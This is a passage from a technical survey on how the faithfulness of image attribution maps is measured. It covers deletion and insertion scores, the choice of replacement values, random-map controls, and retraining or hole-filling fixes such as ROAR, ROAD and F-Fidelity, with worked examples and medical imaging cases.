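Suppose an image has four patches, and a linear model multiplies each patch's value by a weight and adds the results. The weights are (4, 1, 1.5, 2) and the patch values are (0.5, 4, 2, 0.5), so the patches contribute 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the class score is 10. Replacing a patch means setting it to zero.

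One map ranks the patches by contribution (gradient times input), which gives the order 2, 3, 1, 4. A second map ranks them by gradient, which equals the weight, and gives the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

| Patches replaced | Class score, ranked by contribution | Class score, ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

After dividing the class scores by 10, the deletion scores are

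$$\text{contribution: } \tfrac14\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0\big) = 0.375, \qquad \text{gradient: } \tfrac14\big(\tfrac12 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0\big) = 0.60$$

For insertion, the map ranked by contribution produces the curve 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1, and the map ranked by gradient produces 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1:

$$\text{contribution: } \tfrac14\big(0 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + \tfrac12\big) = 0.625, \qquad \text{gradient: } \tfrac14\big(0 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + \tfrac12\big) = 0.40$$

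Ranking by contribution gives the best possible result on both scores, since each step removes the largest contribution left. Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear model with zero as the replacement, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. The gradient map scores worse because patch 1 has the largest weight but a small value, so setting it to zero removes only 2 points. The gradient can still be right about the model, because it describes the effect of small changes, while this test sets the whole patch to zero.

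Each map's deletion and insertion scores add up to 1, as they do whenever patches contribute independently, both scores use the same replacement, and the model gives the fully replaced image a score of zero. The insertion score then adds no information beyond the deletion score, though it does when patches interact.

### Settings that change the number

Papers often omit exactly how these scores were computed, and several settings can change them substantially. One is whether the evaluator tracks the logit or the probability. Suppose the 10 in the example is a logit, and the classifier converts it to a probability by comparing it with the fixed logit of one other class. The table gives the deletion scores and the average over all 24 possible patch orders.

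| Class score tracked | Ranked by contribution | Average of all orders | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, divided by 10 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability, other logit at 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Probability, other logit at 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The same map, the best possible one, scores 0.375 or 0.75. In the bottom row, the classifier is so confident that its probability barely changes until most of the image is removed.

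The choice of class matters most when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it gives a collapsed lung a probability of 0.1 and classifies the X-ray as normal. If the evaluator tracks the true class, the deletion curve starts at 0.1, and almost any map will get a low score, which looks excellent, unless removing regions raises the probability. Petsiuk and colleagues track the predicted class. *Soft-CAM* (2025), which evaluates medical image classifiers, avoids the choice by using only correctly classified images, so its scores don't cover the classifier's errors.

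Comparing attribution methods can be unfair when some produce maps that depend on the class and others don't. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Grad-CAM had a better (lower) deletion score, 0.336, than attention rollout, whose formula ignores the class and which scored 0.413. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, worsened its score to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore have come from its maps being specific to a class.

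Patch size affects both the ranking and the images that the classifier sees. Removing single pixels leaves dots scattered across the image, and Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that changing only a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects, where a tiny change fools the classifier. Larger patches avoid the dots but make differences between maps harder to detect. *Soft-CAM* uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 13 times the area of Samek and colleagues' squares. On 70 chest X-rays, *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* zeroed single pixels for Grad-CAM but whole segments for LIME, so a difference between the two results could come from the units as easily as from the maps.

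The resolution of the map can affect the two scores in opposite ways. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computed maps on grids of different sizes and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Its explanation is that a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence early.

For colour images, an attribution method may give each pixel three values, which must be reduced to one before the pixels can be ranked. *FRInGe* (2026) uses the largest absolute value of the three. Because this ignores the sign, pixels with strong evidence against the class also rank near the top, and removing them raises the class score.

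The number of steps varies from 128 in *What Pixels Are Enough?* to 10 in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024). Fewer steps save time, since each one requires another run of the classifier, but the order of the pixels within a batch then has no effect on the score. With few steps, the way the area under the curve is calculated also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) averages the insertion curve without its starting point. This makes little difference when every pixel is a separate step, but it would raise the insertion score in the four-patch example from 0.625 to 0.75. With 100 steps, the difference would be only 0.005.

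Evaluators may also rescale the curve so that the original image scores 1 and the emptied image scores 0. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Without rescaling, a film that starts at a probability of 0.6 will tend to get a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.99, even if both maps are equally good. In the bottom row of the table above, the emptied image still has a probability of 0.27, and rescaling changes the best map's score from 0.75 to 0.66. Rescaling fails when the emptied image scores about the same as the original, because it then divides by almost zero. This could happen with a classifier that classifies a blank film as normal.

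Some evaluators use only the start of the curve because they care little about the order of unimportant regions. Poolpol and colleagues report both versions. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a class-specific relative of attention rollout, tied at 0.336 over the whole curve. Over the first 30% of the image, gradient attention rollout was ahead, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117, although the confidence intervals overlapped. These scores can't be compared directly with the whole-curve scores, because the area under 30% of a probability curve cannot exceed 0.30. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes a case where the cut-off would matter more, in which integrated gradients produced by far the steepest early drop of three methods before the curve levelled off.

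The last decision is how to average over images. A plain average gives most weight to the most common class, which in medical collections is often the healthy one. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged within each class before averaging the three classes. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) tracks the classifier's accuracy over many images instead of its class score. Accuracy does not reflect drops too small to change the classifier's decision, such as a fall in the probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.60.

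Wickstrøm and colleagues compared LRP, gradient maps and a version of SHAP on 500 images from PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. They could make any of the three methods come first by changing only the number of pixels per step, the replacement and whether they normalised the map's values, all within common practice. Some of the winning margins were small. In one case, SHAP won with a score of 19.55 against 19.95. They recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks, which requires far more computation.

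Stating the settings takes much less effort. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states most of them in one sentence: 100 steps including both endpoints, the softmax probability of the target class, and the dataset's mean colour as the replacement for both deletion and insertion.

### The random-map control

A deletion score has no fixed meaning because so many settings affect it. In the four-patch example, the gradient map scores 0.60. A random order of the patches would score 0.50 on average, and the worst possible order would score 0.625, so the gradient map does worse than chance and almost as badly as any map could. The score of 0.75 in the bottom row of the earlier table is higher, but it is better than chance, because a random order would score 0.84 under those settings.

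The random-map control is the score that a random ranking gets on the same images, with the same classifier and settings. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports this control for images of silicon wafers. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on one convolutional network, where random rankings scored 0.498, and 0.544 on another, where random rankings scored 0.508. Attention rollout on a transformer scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random rankings. Without the random scores, a reader would know that attention rollout did best but not that Grad-CAM's rankings were little or no better than chance.

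The control can also show that a method works on one set of images but fails on another. Samek and colleagues ran one scene classifier on two collections of photographs. Gradient maps at first did clearly better than random rankings on the collection that supplied the classifier's training data, but worse on the other. The researchers suggest that gradients are less informative on images unlike the training data.

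The chance level can change even when the classifier and images stay the same. In Poolpol and colleagues' study, random rankings scored 0.512 when the software hid patches from the transformer's attention and 0.355 when it painted them black. A deletion score of 0.35 would therefore be very good with the first method but no better than chance with the second.

Petsiuk and colleagues' original comparison has no random-map control, which makes its scores harder to interpret. All four attribution methods had lower deletion scores (better) and lower insertion scores (worse) on the VGG16 network than on ResNet50. RISE, for example, scored 0.098 for deletion and 0.666 for insertion on VGG16, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 on ResNet50. A network that gives lower probabilities overall would produce this pattern whatever the maps were like.

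A fair control removes regions of the same size and shape as those the map highlights. Grad-CAM highlights smooth blobs, while a random ranking of single pixels scatters holes across the image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that removing isolated pixels can lower the class score regardless of the information they contained. Random pixels can then look as important as a tumour. Randomly ranking patches instead of pixels reduces this problem.

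The area between the curves has a chance level of zero. A random ranking and its reverse are equally likely, so the two curves coincide on average, whatever replacement method is used. A large area for random rankings is therefore not a sign that the replacement method is biased, although Hsieh and colleagues treat it as one. If the area stays above or below zero over many random rankings, the more likely cause is an error in the code or a ranking that isn't truly random. Over a few rankings, it may just be noise.

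### Necessity and sufficiency

If replacing a region removes its information and does nothing else, the deletion score measures how fast the classifier loses its answer when the highest-ranked regions disappear and the rest of the image stays. This is a test of necessity. The insertion score measures how fast those regions restore the answer without the rest, which is a test of sufficiency. Both scores are averages of quantities defined earlier:

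$$\text{deletion} = f(x) - \overline{\mathrm{comp}}, \qquad \text{insertion} = f(x) - \overline{\mathrm{suff}}$$

The bar means the average over all cut-offs, from none of the image to all of it, using the same replacement as the score.

Both scores test nested groups of regions, since the top two regions always include the top one. Møller and colleagues prove that if the best groups of each size are also nested, the ranking with the highest insertion score identifies all of them. Otherwise no single ranking can, as when one region is the best choice alone but two others make the best pair.

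The pneumothorax classifier that uses a lung edge and a chest drain shows how deletion and insertion scores can differ. Suppose the film is divided into four equal patches, one with the lung edge, one with the drain and two with background. Two attribution maps both rank the lung edge first, but one ranks the drain second and the other ranks it last, so a developer looking at the latter would not suspect that the classifier uses the drain. The class score is 0.9 when the visible patches are enough for the classifier to predict pneumothorax and 0.1 otherwise.

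| What the classifier needs | Position of the drain in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge or drain | Second | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Lung edge or drain | Last | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lung edge and drain | Second | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Lung edge and drain | Last | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When either region is enough for the classifier, both maps get the same insertion score, because inserting the lung edge alone restores the answer. Only the deletion score is worse for the map that misses the drain. When the classifier needs both regions, removing the lung edge alone changes the answer, so only the insertion score differs between the maps. A developer who doesn't know which kind of classifier they have needs both scores to catch a map that misses the drain.

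## How the replacement value changes the result

In the four-patch example, removing a patch meant setting it to zero, and the map that ranked patches by contribution got the best possible score. Now suppose the evaluator darkens each patch by one unit instead. The model is still linear with weights (4, 1, 1.5, 2), so darkening a patch lowers the class score by that patch's weight, whatever its value was. (Some values drop below zero, which is normal in images that software has standardised.)

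| Patches darkened | Class score, ranked by contribution | Class score, ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Dividing by 10 as before gives a deletion score of 0.644 for the contribution map and 0.456 for the gradient map. A random order would average 0.575. The contribution map now does worse than chance, and the gradient map has the best possible score.

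The reason is easy to see in a linear model. Replacing the value $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the class score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the best ranking puts the largest drops first. Each choice of $r_i$ gives a different set of drops:

| Replacement | Drop for patches 1 to 4 | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| One unit darker | 4, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| Uniform grey with value 2 | −6, 2, 0, −3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |

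With grey, patch 3 appears irrelevant because it already has the value 2, and replacing patch 1 raises the score. All three rows are exact, but the evaluator's choice of replacement determines whether a row compares the model's score with its score for a black patch, a slightly darker patch, or a grey one.

Shanklin and colleagues left open whether the replacement value affects what is measured or how well it is measured. In this example it can only affect what is measured, because the formula specifies the model's output for every possible image and no image is out of distribution.

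The choice of replacement value can also favour one attribution method. For a linear model, integrated gradients with reference $r$ equals $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so no other map can score better in a deletion test that uses the same $r$ as the replacement. An evaluator who uses black as both the reference and the replacement gives integrated gradients an advantage over a method that uses another reference.

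### Adding noise to a linear model

Picard and colleagues proved that several methods are optimal when the replacement value is zero. They also state a result for noise, where the evaluator adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. They conclude that the gradient map and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, then get the best deletion scores.

The second result, as stated, has the wrong sign. The added noise averages +½, so on average it brightens the pixels and raises the score wherever the weight is positive. The curve stays lowest when the pixels with the lowest weights are changed first, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. In the four-patch example, the expected score rises from 10 to 14.25, and the gradient ranking gets the worst possible deletion score.

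The result does hold if the evaluator subtracts the noise, which darkens each pixel by half a unit on average. If the noise averages zero, the expected score of a linear model never changes, so all rankings tie. Picard and colleagues are still right on the broader point that the choice of replacement determines which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model.

### Eleven replacements on a real classifier

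Picard and colleagues tested how much the replacement value matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used over 2,000 images and 11 replacements. Five were plain colours: black, a random colour, the mean and median colours of the dataset, and the mean colour of the image itself. The others were two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies.

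The deletion rankings depended so much on the replacement value that an evaluator could pick one to favour a particular method. The rankings were just as unreliable on a vision transformer, and combining deletion with insertion did not make them more reliable. Blücher and colleagues had found their symmetric relevance gain fairly stable across replacements. Picard and colleagues tested it with ten replacements on 12 methods and found it unstable. They suspect the earlier study used only replacements that remove little information.

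Insertion rankings, by contrast, hardly changed on the ResNet-50, though they varied somewhat more on the transformer. Picard and colleagues don't consider this stability a good reason to prefer insertion, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images (those unlike the images the network was trained on). Most of the deletion score came from images that were still close to the originals.

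The difference arises from where the two curves start. Deletion starts from an intact photograph, and much of the area under its curve accumulates before the photograph has changed much. Insertion starts from an emptied image, so a map scores well if it takes only a few steps to make the input resemble the images the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues think insertion rankings are stable because they mostly reward this, whatever the replacement value. Their explanation fits the curves and is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Whether or not it is correct, a stable ranking does not necessarily order maps by faithfulness.

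Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements for deletion and insertion, a convention that Møller and colleagues call standard. If a map does well on one score and badly on the other, the cause may therefore be the replacements rather than any difference between necessity and sufficiency.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues required a good replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the logits shrink as the replacement covers more of the image. They measured closeness by the distance between the network's internal features for the altered image and those for the nearest training image.

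None of the existing replacements met both requirements. Those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data. Many were also not neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 images made entirely of replacement pixels, it confidently assigned most of them to a class. The network may therefore treat a grey or noisy rectangle as evidence, even though it looks empty to a person.

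Their own proposal is to construct a separate replacement image for each network. They keep the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, $m$, and search for the phases $\varphi$, which determine where light and dark areas fall, that bring the network's last internal features as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| g\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

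Here $g$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into pixels. If the features reach zero, only the constant terms of the last layer contribute to the logits, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The resulting images varied greatly between networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is neutral for all of them.

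This replacement achieved a better balance than the existing ones, but the evidence is limited. The search may not find the best image. The measure of familiarity also uses the same kind of internal features that the method drives to zero, so part of the good result follows from the design. Even if the full image produces no features, a piece of it may produce some when an evaluator pastes it into a chest X-ray, next to real anatomy and with a visible edge.

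Picard and colleagues considered filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model, but rejected this because the content depends on the rest of the image. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If part of that background is removed, a generative model will fill it with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the evidence the classifier uses will still be in the image.

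### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

The second requirement is a response to a well-known objection to removal tests, which runs as follows:

1. Training shapes a classifier's responses only to images like those in the training data.
2. An image with black, blurred or noisy patches is unlike them.
3. The class score may therefore fall because evidence has gone, or because the image is strange.
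4. The deletion curve records only the total fall.

If all four are true, a steep deletion curve does not establish that the map found the evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) provide the best-known evidence for the third premise in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held plenty of information, so a lack of information cannot explain the original network's drop in accuracy. However, the retrained networks are different models and may have learned to use evidence that the original one ignored.

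Text classifiers allow a cleaner comparison. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, deleted random words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy fell up to 10.45 points further when they replaced the words' numerical representations with zeros than when they used a special mask token. They removed the same amount of text in both cases, so the difference must come from the replacement.

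Hooker and colleagues also give an artificial example in which they attribute a drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs, but it is less convincing than it looks. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. A ranking that put the other 12 first, which they call the worst possible, still made accuracy fall quickly. All 16 features share a source of noise, and the fitted model uses the 12 to cancel it. The 12 are suppressors, like the empty corner of the film in the earlier example, so the drop in accuracy correctly shows that the model depends on them.

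Hase and colleagues accept that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but say the third premise misdescribes it. For a given trained model, they argue, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

People expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from data, but the choice of replacement value can prevent a deletion score from doing so. Suppose a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and the evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training. The score after removal is always the model's response to the mask token, and that response depends largely on the model's design and its random initial weights. The deletion score accurately measures the effect of the replacement, but it is a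 poor measure of what the model has learned from data.

This version seems stronger because it doesn't require dividing one drop between two causes. In practice, it means that two training runs could produce classifiers that agree on every real X-ray but give the same map different deletion scores, because they respond differently to black squares.

### The same distortion for every method

One could argue that evaluators mostly want to compare attribution methods, and that the distortion doesn't change the ranking. Every method is tested with the same classifier, images and replacement value, so the distortion would affect them all equally.

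This works only if strangeness lowers the score by the same amount whichever pixels the evaluator removes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* found that isolated holes can lower the score on their own, so the amount differs between a compact map and a scattered one. Suppose that removing the top regions of a compact map lowers the class score by 0.30 through lost evidence and 0.05 through strangeness, while the figures for a scattered map are 0.10 and 0.35. The scattered map then ranks higher, with a total drop of 0.45 against 0.35, although its top regions held only a third as much evidence.

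In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the reply on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network counts the pixels of each colour on a list and reports the most common colour, so the relevant pixels are known. They built one version that ignores colours outside the list, and another in which those colours activate extra channels with random connections, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar input.

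They then ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the truth, and compared this ranking with the rankings from the removal tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Test | Network ignores unknown colours | Unknown colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

If the disturbance had affected all methods equally, the correlations would have stayed the same. Instead, Insertion's correlation with the truth disappeared, which fits Picard and colleagues' worry about how much of its score comes from strange images. The left-hand column shows only moderate agreement even without any disturbance, so unfamiliar input is not the only weakness of these tests. The size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues wired the extra channels, so it cannot be used to predict the size in a trained medical classifier.

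Even a distortion that affects every method equally can ruin a comparison if it is too large. If the first few black patches confuse the classifier, all the curves fall together and show little difference between the maps. Poolpol and colleagues suspect this happened in their breast MRI study, where most methods scored close to random rankings when black patches were used.

### Black, blur and noise in medical images

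Black areas in a medical image are often findings, so a blacked-out region may not look like a foreign object as it would in an ordinary photograph. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and fluid is dark on some MRI sequences and bright on others. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that a pneumothorax can appear as a missing lung boundary or missing contrast. Blacking out part of the lung could therefore add evidence of a collapse instead of removing it, in which case a faithful map would get a poor deletion score.

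The replacement value can also happen to match the values that indicate disease. Geiger and colleagues give the example of manometry, a recording of pressure along the gullet, where low values show that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Setting those values to zero changes almost nothing, so the diseased region appears irrelevant. They focus mainly on the reference image in integrated gradients, but the arithmetic is the same as for patch 3 in the grey example, where $x_i - r_i$ was zero.

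Blurring a small nodule may make it look like healthy tissue, which replaces evidence of disease with evidence of health. The drop in the classifier's score then measures the difference between disease and health, rather than between disease and no information. A hazy patch of pneumonia is already smooth, so much of it may survive the blurring. Explaining a normal scan is harder still, because blurred healthy tissue may still look healthy.

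*Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) describes similar difficulties with models that outline structures in scans. Large areas of medical images have little texture, so blurring them has a negligible effect. Blacking out a dark background is pointless, and some lesions are themselves almost black or a single shade. Noise changes nothing if it is weak and damages the image if it is strong.

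Geiger and colleagues tested whether removal tests work on medical data, using manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They took maps from integrated gradients and erased everything outside the region that experts had marked as diseased. They expected the edited maps to produce steep drops in the classifier's confidence, but found no such drops on any of the three datasets, so they stopped treating the tests as a measure of faithfulness in their medical settings.

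They offer two explanations but could not distinguish between them. The classifier may use information outside the region the experts outlined, or the result may mostly reflect how unusual the altered images are. The first explanation would support the test, because a map confined to the outlined region would then be unfaithful and should score poorly.

In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, Manna and Sett (2024) also suspect that insertion and deletion scores are severely misleading, because evaluators do not check whether the altered images are off-distribution. They want physicians to review the explanations instead, but that would check plausibility rather than faithfulness.

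One direct check is to apply the same replacement where there is no evidence to remove. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) did this for mammograms, using software that fills a gap with artificial healthy tissue. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.89 on the original images. It fell to 0.83 when the software replaced the tumour masses, and to 0.88 when the software replaced tissue in the healthy images instead.

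Most of the drop in AUC to 0.83 probably reflects lost evidence. If the artificial tissue had lowered cancer scores merely by looking strange, replacing tissue in healthy images would have lowered their scores too and raised the AUC, but the AUC fell slightly. An evaluator who uses black squares or blur can run the same check by covering regions of healthy scans and seeing whether the class score changes.

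## Attempts to remove the replacement problem

Covering healthy tissue can show that a replacement distorts the class score, but it doesn't remove the distortion. Most proposed fixes change either the classifier, so that it handles incomplete images better, or the replacement, so that the images look more complete. A few change only how the faithfulness score is calculated.

### Retraining the classifier

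The best-known repair is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues proposed. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour and save the results as a new dataset. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each dataset and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
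4. Repeat the training five times and average.

The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the attribution method. The new networks are trained on images with mean-coloured holes, so test images with such holes no longer differ from their training data in this way. Training them takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 modified datasets and 2,700 training runs to test 18 attribution methods on three photograph collections, both removing and keeping the top pixels.

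Several standard methods did worse than random rankings. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

The edge detector does not use the classifier. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared both compute 15 gradient maps on noisy copies of the image. VarGrad takes the variance of these maps, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

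Part of the failure comes from Hooker and colleagues ranking pixels by signed values, which put pixels with strongly negative gradients last. Squaring the values, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, raised all three standard methods slightly above random. The poor result for gradients therefore doesn't apply to the original gradient map, which uses absolute values.

A map's smoothness also affects its ROAR score. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and found that with integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did far better, and the paper's own maps matched it once they were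 smoothed. A network can probably guess a lone missing pixel from its neighbours, which would give blob-shaped maps an advantage whether or not the classifier used the whole blob.

### A new network may use different evidence

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR tests a series of new networks, so its results depend more on which features matter in the dataset than on the original model. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies only on the chest drain, although every positive film also shows the lung edge. A faithful map marks the drain. When ROAR blanks out the drain on every film, the new network learns to use the lung edge, so accuracy hardly falls. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map a bad score and gives a good score to a map that also marks the lung edge, which the original classifier ignored.

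Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the image may contain the same information elsewhere, and testing at several levels of removal should reveal a sharp drop once the last copy is removed. They exclude models that ignore some inputs, such as a rule that uses only one of two redundant features, because for these models a random ranking can beat the best possible one. They consider deep networks exempt from this problem, since every pixel can contribute to the output. The drain classifier is a deep network, but it behaves much like the excluded rule, so the exemption is doubtful for the shortcuts a developer most wants to find.

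### Reading the class from the holes

The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early that the positions of missing pixels are an extra cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The new network can read the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly.

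To measure the leak, they trained a network on the masks alone, which show which pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

They also describe the leak mathematically. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered image, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

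$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the holes are filled with a colour that appears nowhere else in the image, anyone can recover the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

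The leak keeps accuracy high, which makes a map look worse when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and better when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. In Rong and colleagues' retraining experiment, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four methods under the first order and best under the second.

### Filling holes from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues' own method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

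$$x_{ij} = \tfrac16 \sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If the four direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel is set to 0.5. When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each is an unknown in the other's equation, and the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect filled pixels from their exact match to the averages.

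The table gives rank correlations between evaluations of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and original, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

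Because the last two correlations are so high, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. It also means that ROAD tests the original classifier, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

They suggest that the leak caused much of the earlier disagreement between the two orders, and one of their results supports this. When they removed the top half of the pixels, as ranked by smoothed integrated gradients, retrained networks reached 75.0% accuracy with mean-coloured holes and 67.5% with filled ones. The untouched pixels were the same in both cases, so the extra accuracy probably came from the visible holes.

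Two other results in the same paper suggest that the leak is only part of the explanation. Neighbour filling improved agreement between the orders just as much for the original network, which had never trained on images with holes and so could not have learned which hole goes with which class. Rong and colleagues also filled the holes with a generative network, which hid the mask even better, but agreement was then only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without.

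The gain also only partly carried over to Food-101, a dataset of larger food photographs. With retraining, neighbour filling raised agreement between the orders from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on this dataset are often so close that small differences change the ranking. Even so, X-rays are closer in size to Food-101 photographs than to CIFAR-10 images, so an evaluator shouldn't count on the 0.58.

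Neighbour filling acts like a local blur, so it can leave some of the evidence in place. When the same top-ranked half of the pixels was removed from CIFAR-10 images, the original network classified 45.6% correctly with neighbour filling and 14.7% with the mean colour. The neighbour-filled images are less strange, but they may also contain more of the original evidence, and the accuracies alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

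### Training one model to tolerate gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with random pixels or patches missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the image. Random masks are unrelated to the class, so the copy cannot learn to predict the class from them, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every attribution method. Eval-X, an earlier method described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), similarly trains a stand-in model on images where each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked.

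F-Fidelity also limits how much the evaluator removes, so that the test images resemble those used for fine-tuning. If the map's top region contains $s$ of the image's $n$ patches, the evaluator removes a random sample of that region with at most

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

patches, where $\alpha$ is a chosen share. With 196 patches, a top region of 60, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first quantity is 30 and the second is 19.6, so 19 patches go. The evaluator draws many such samples and averages the loss of accuracy, then does the same for the low-ranked patches.

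Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity against a known ranking. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's maps, so the correct order ran from the least noisy to the noisiest. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did. The ordinary removal test sometimes rated completely random maps above maps that matched the ground truth.

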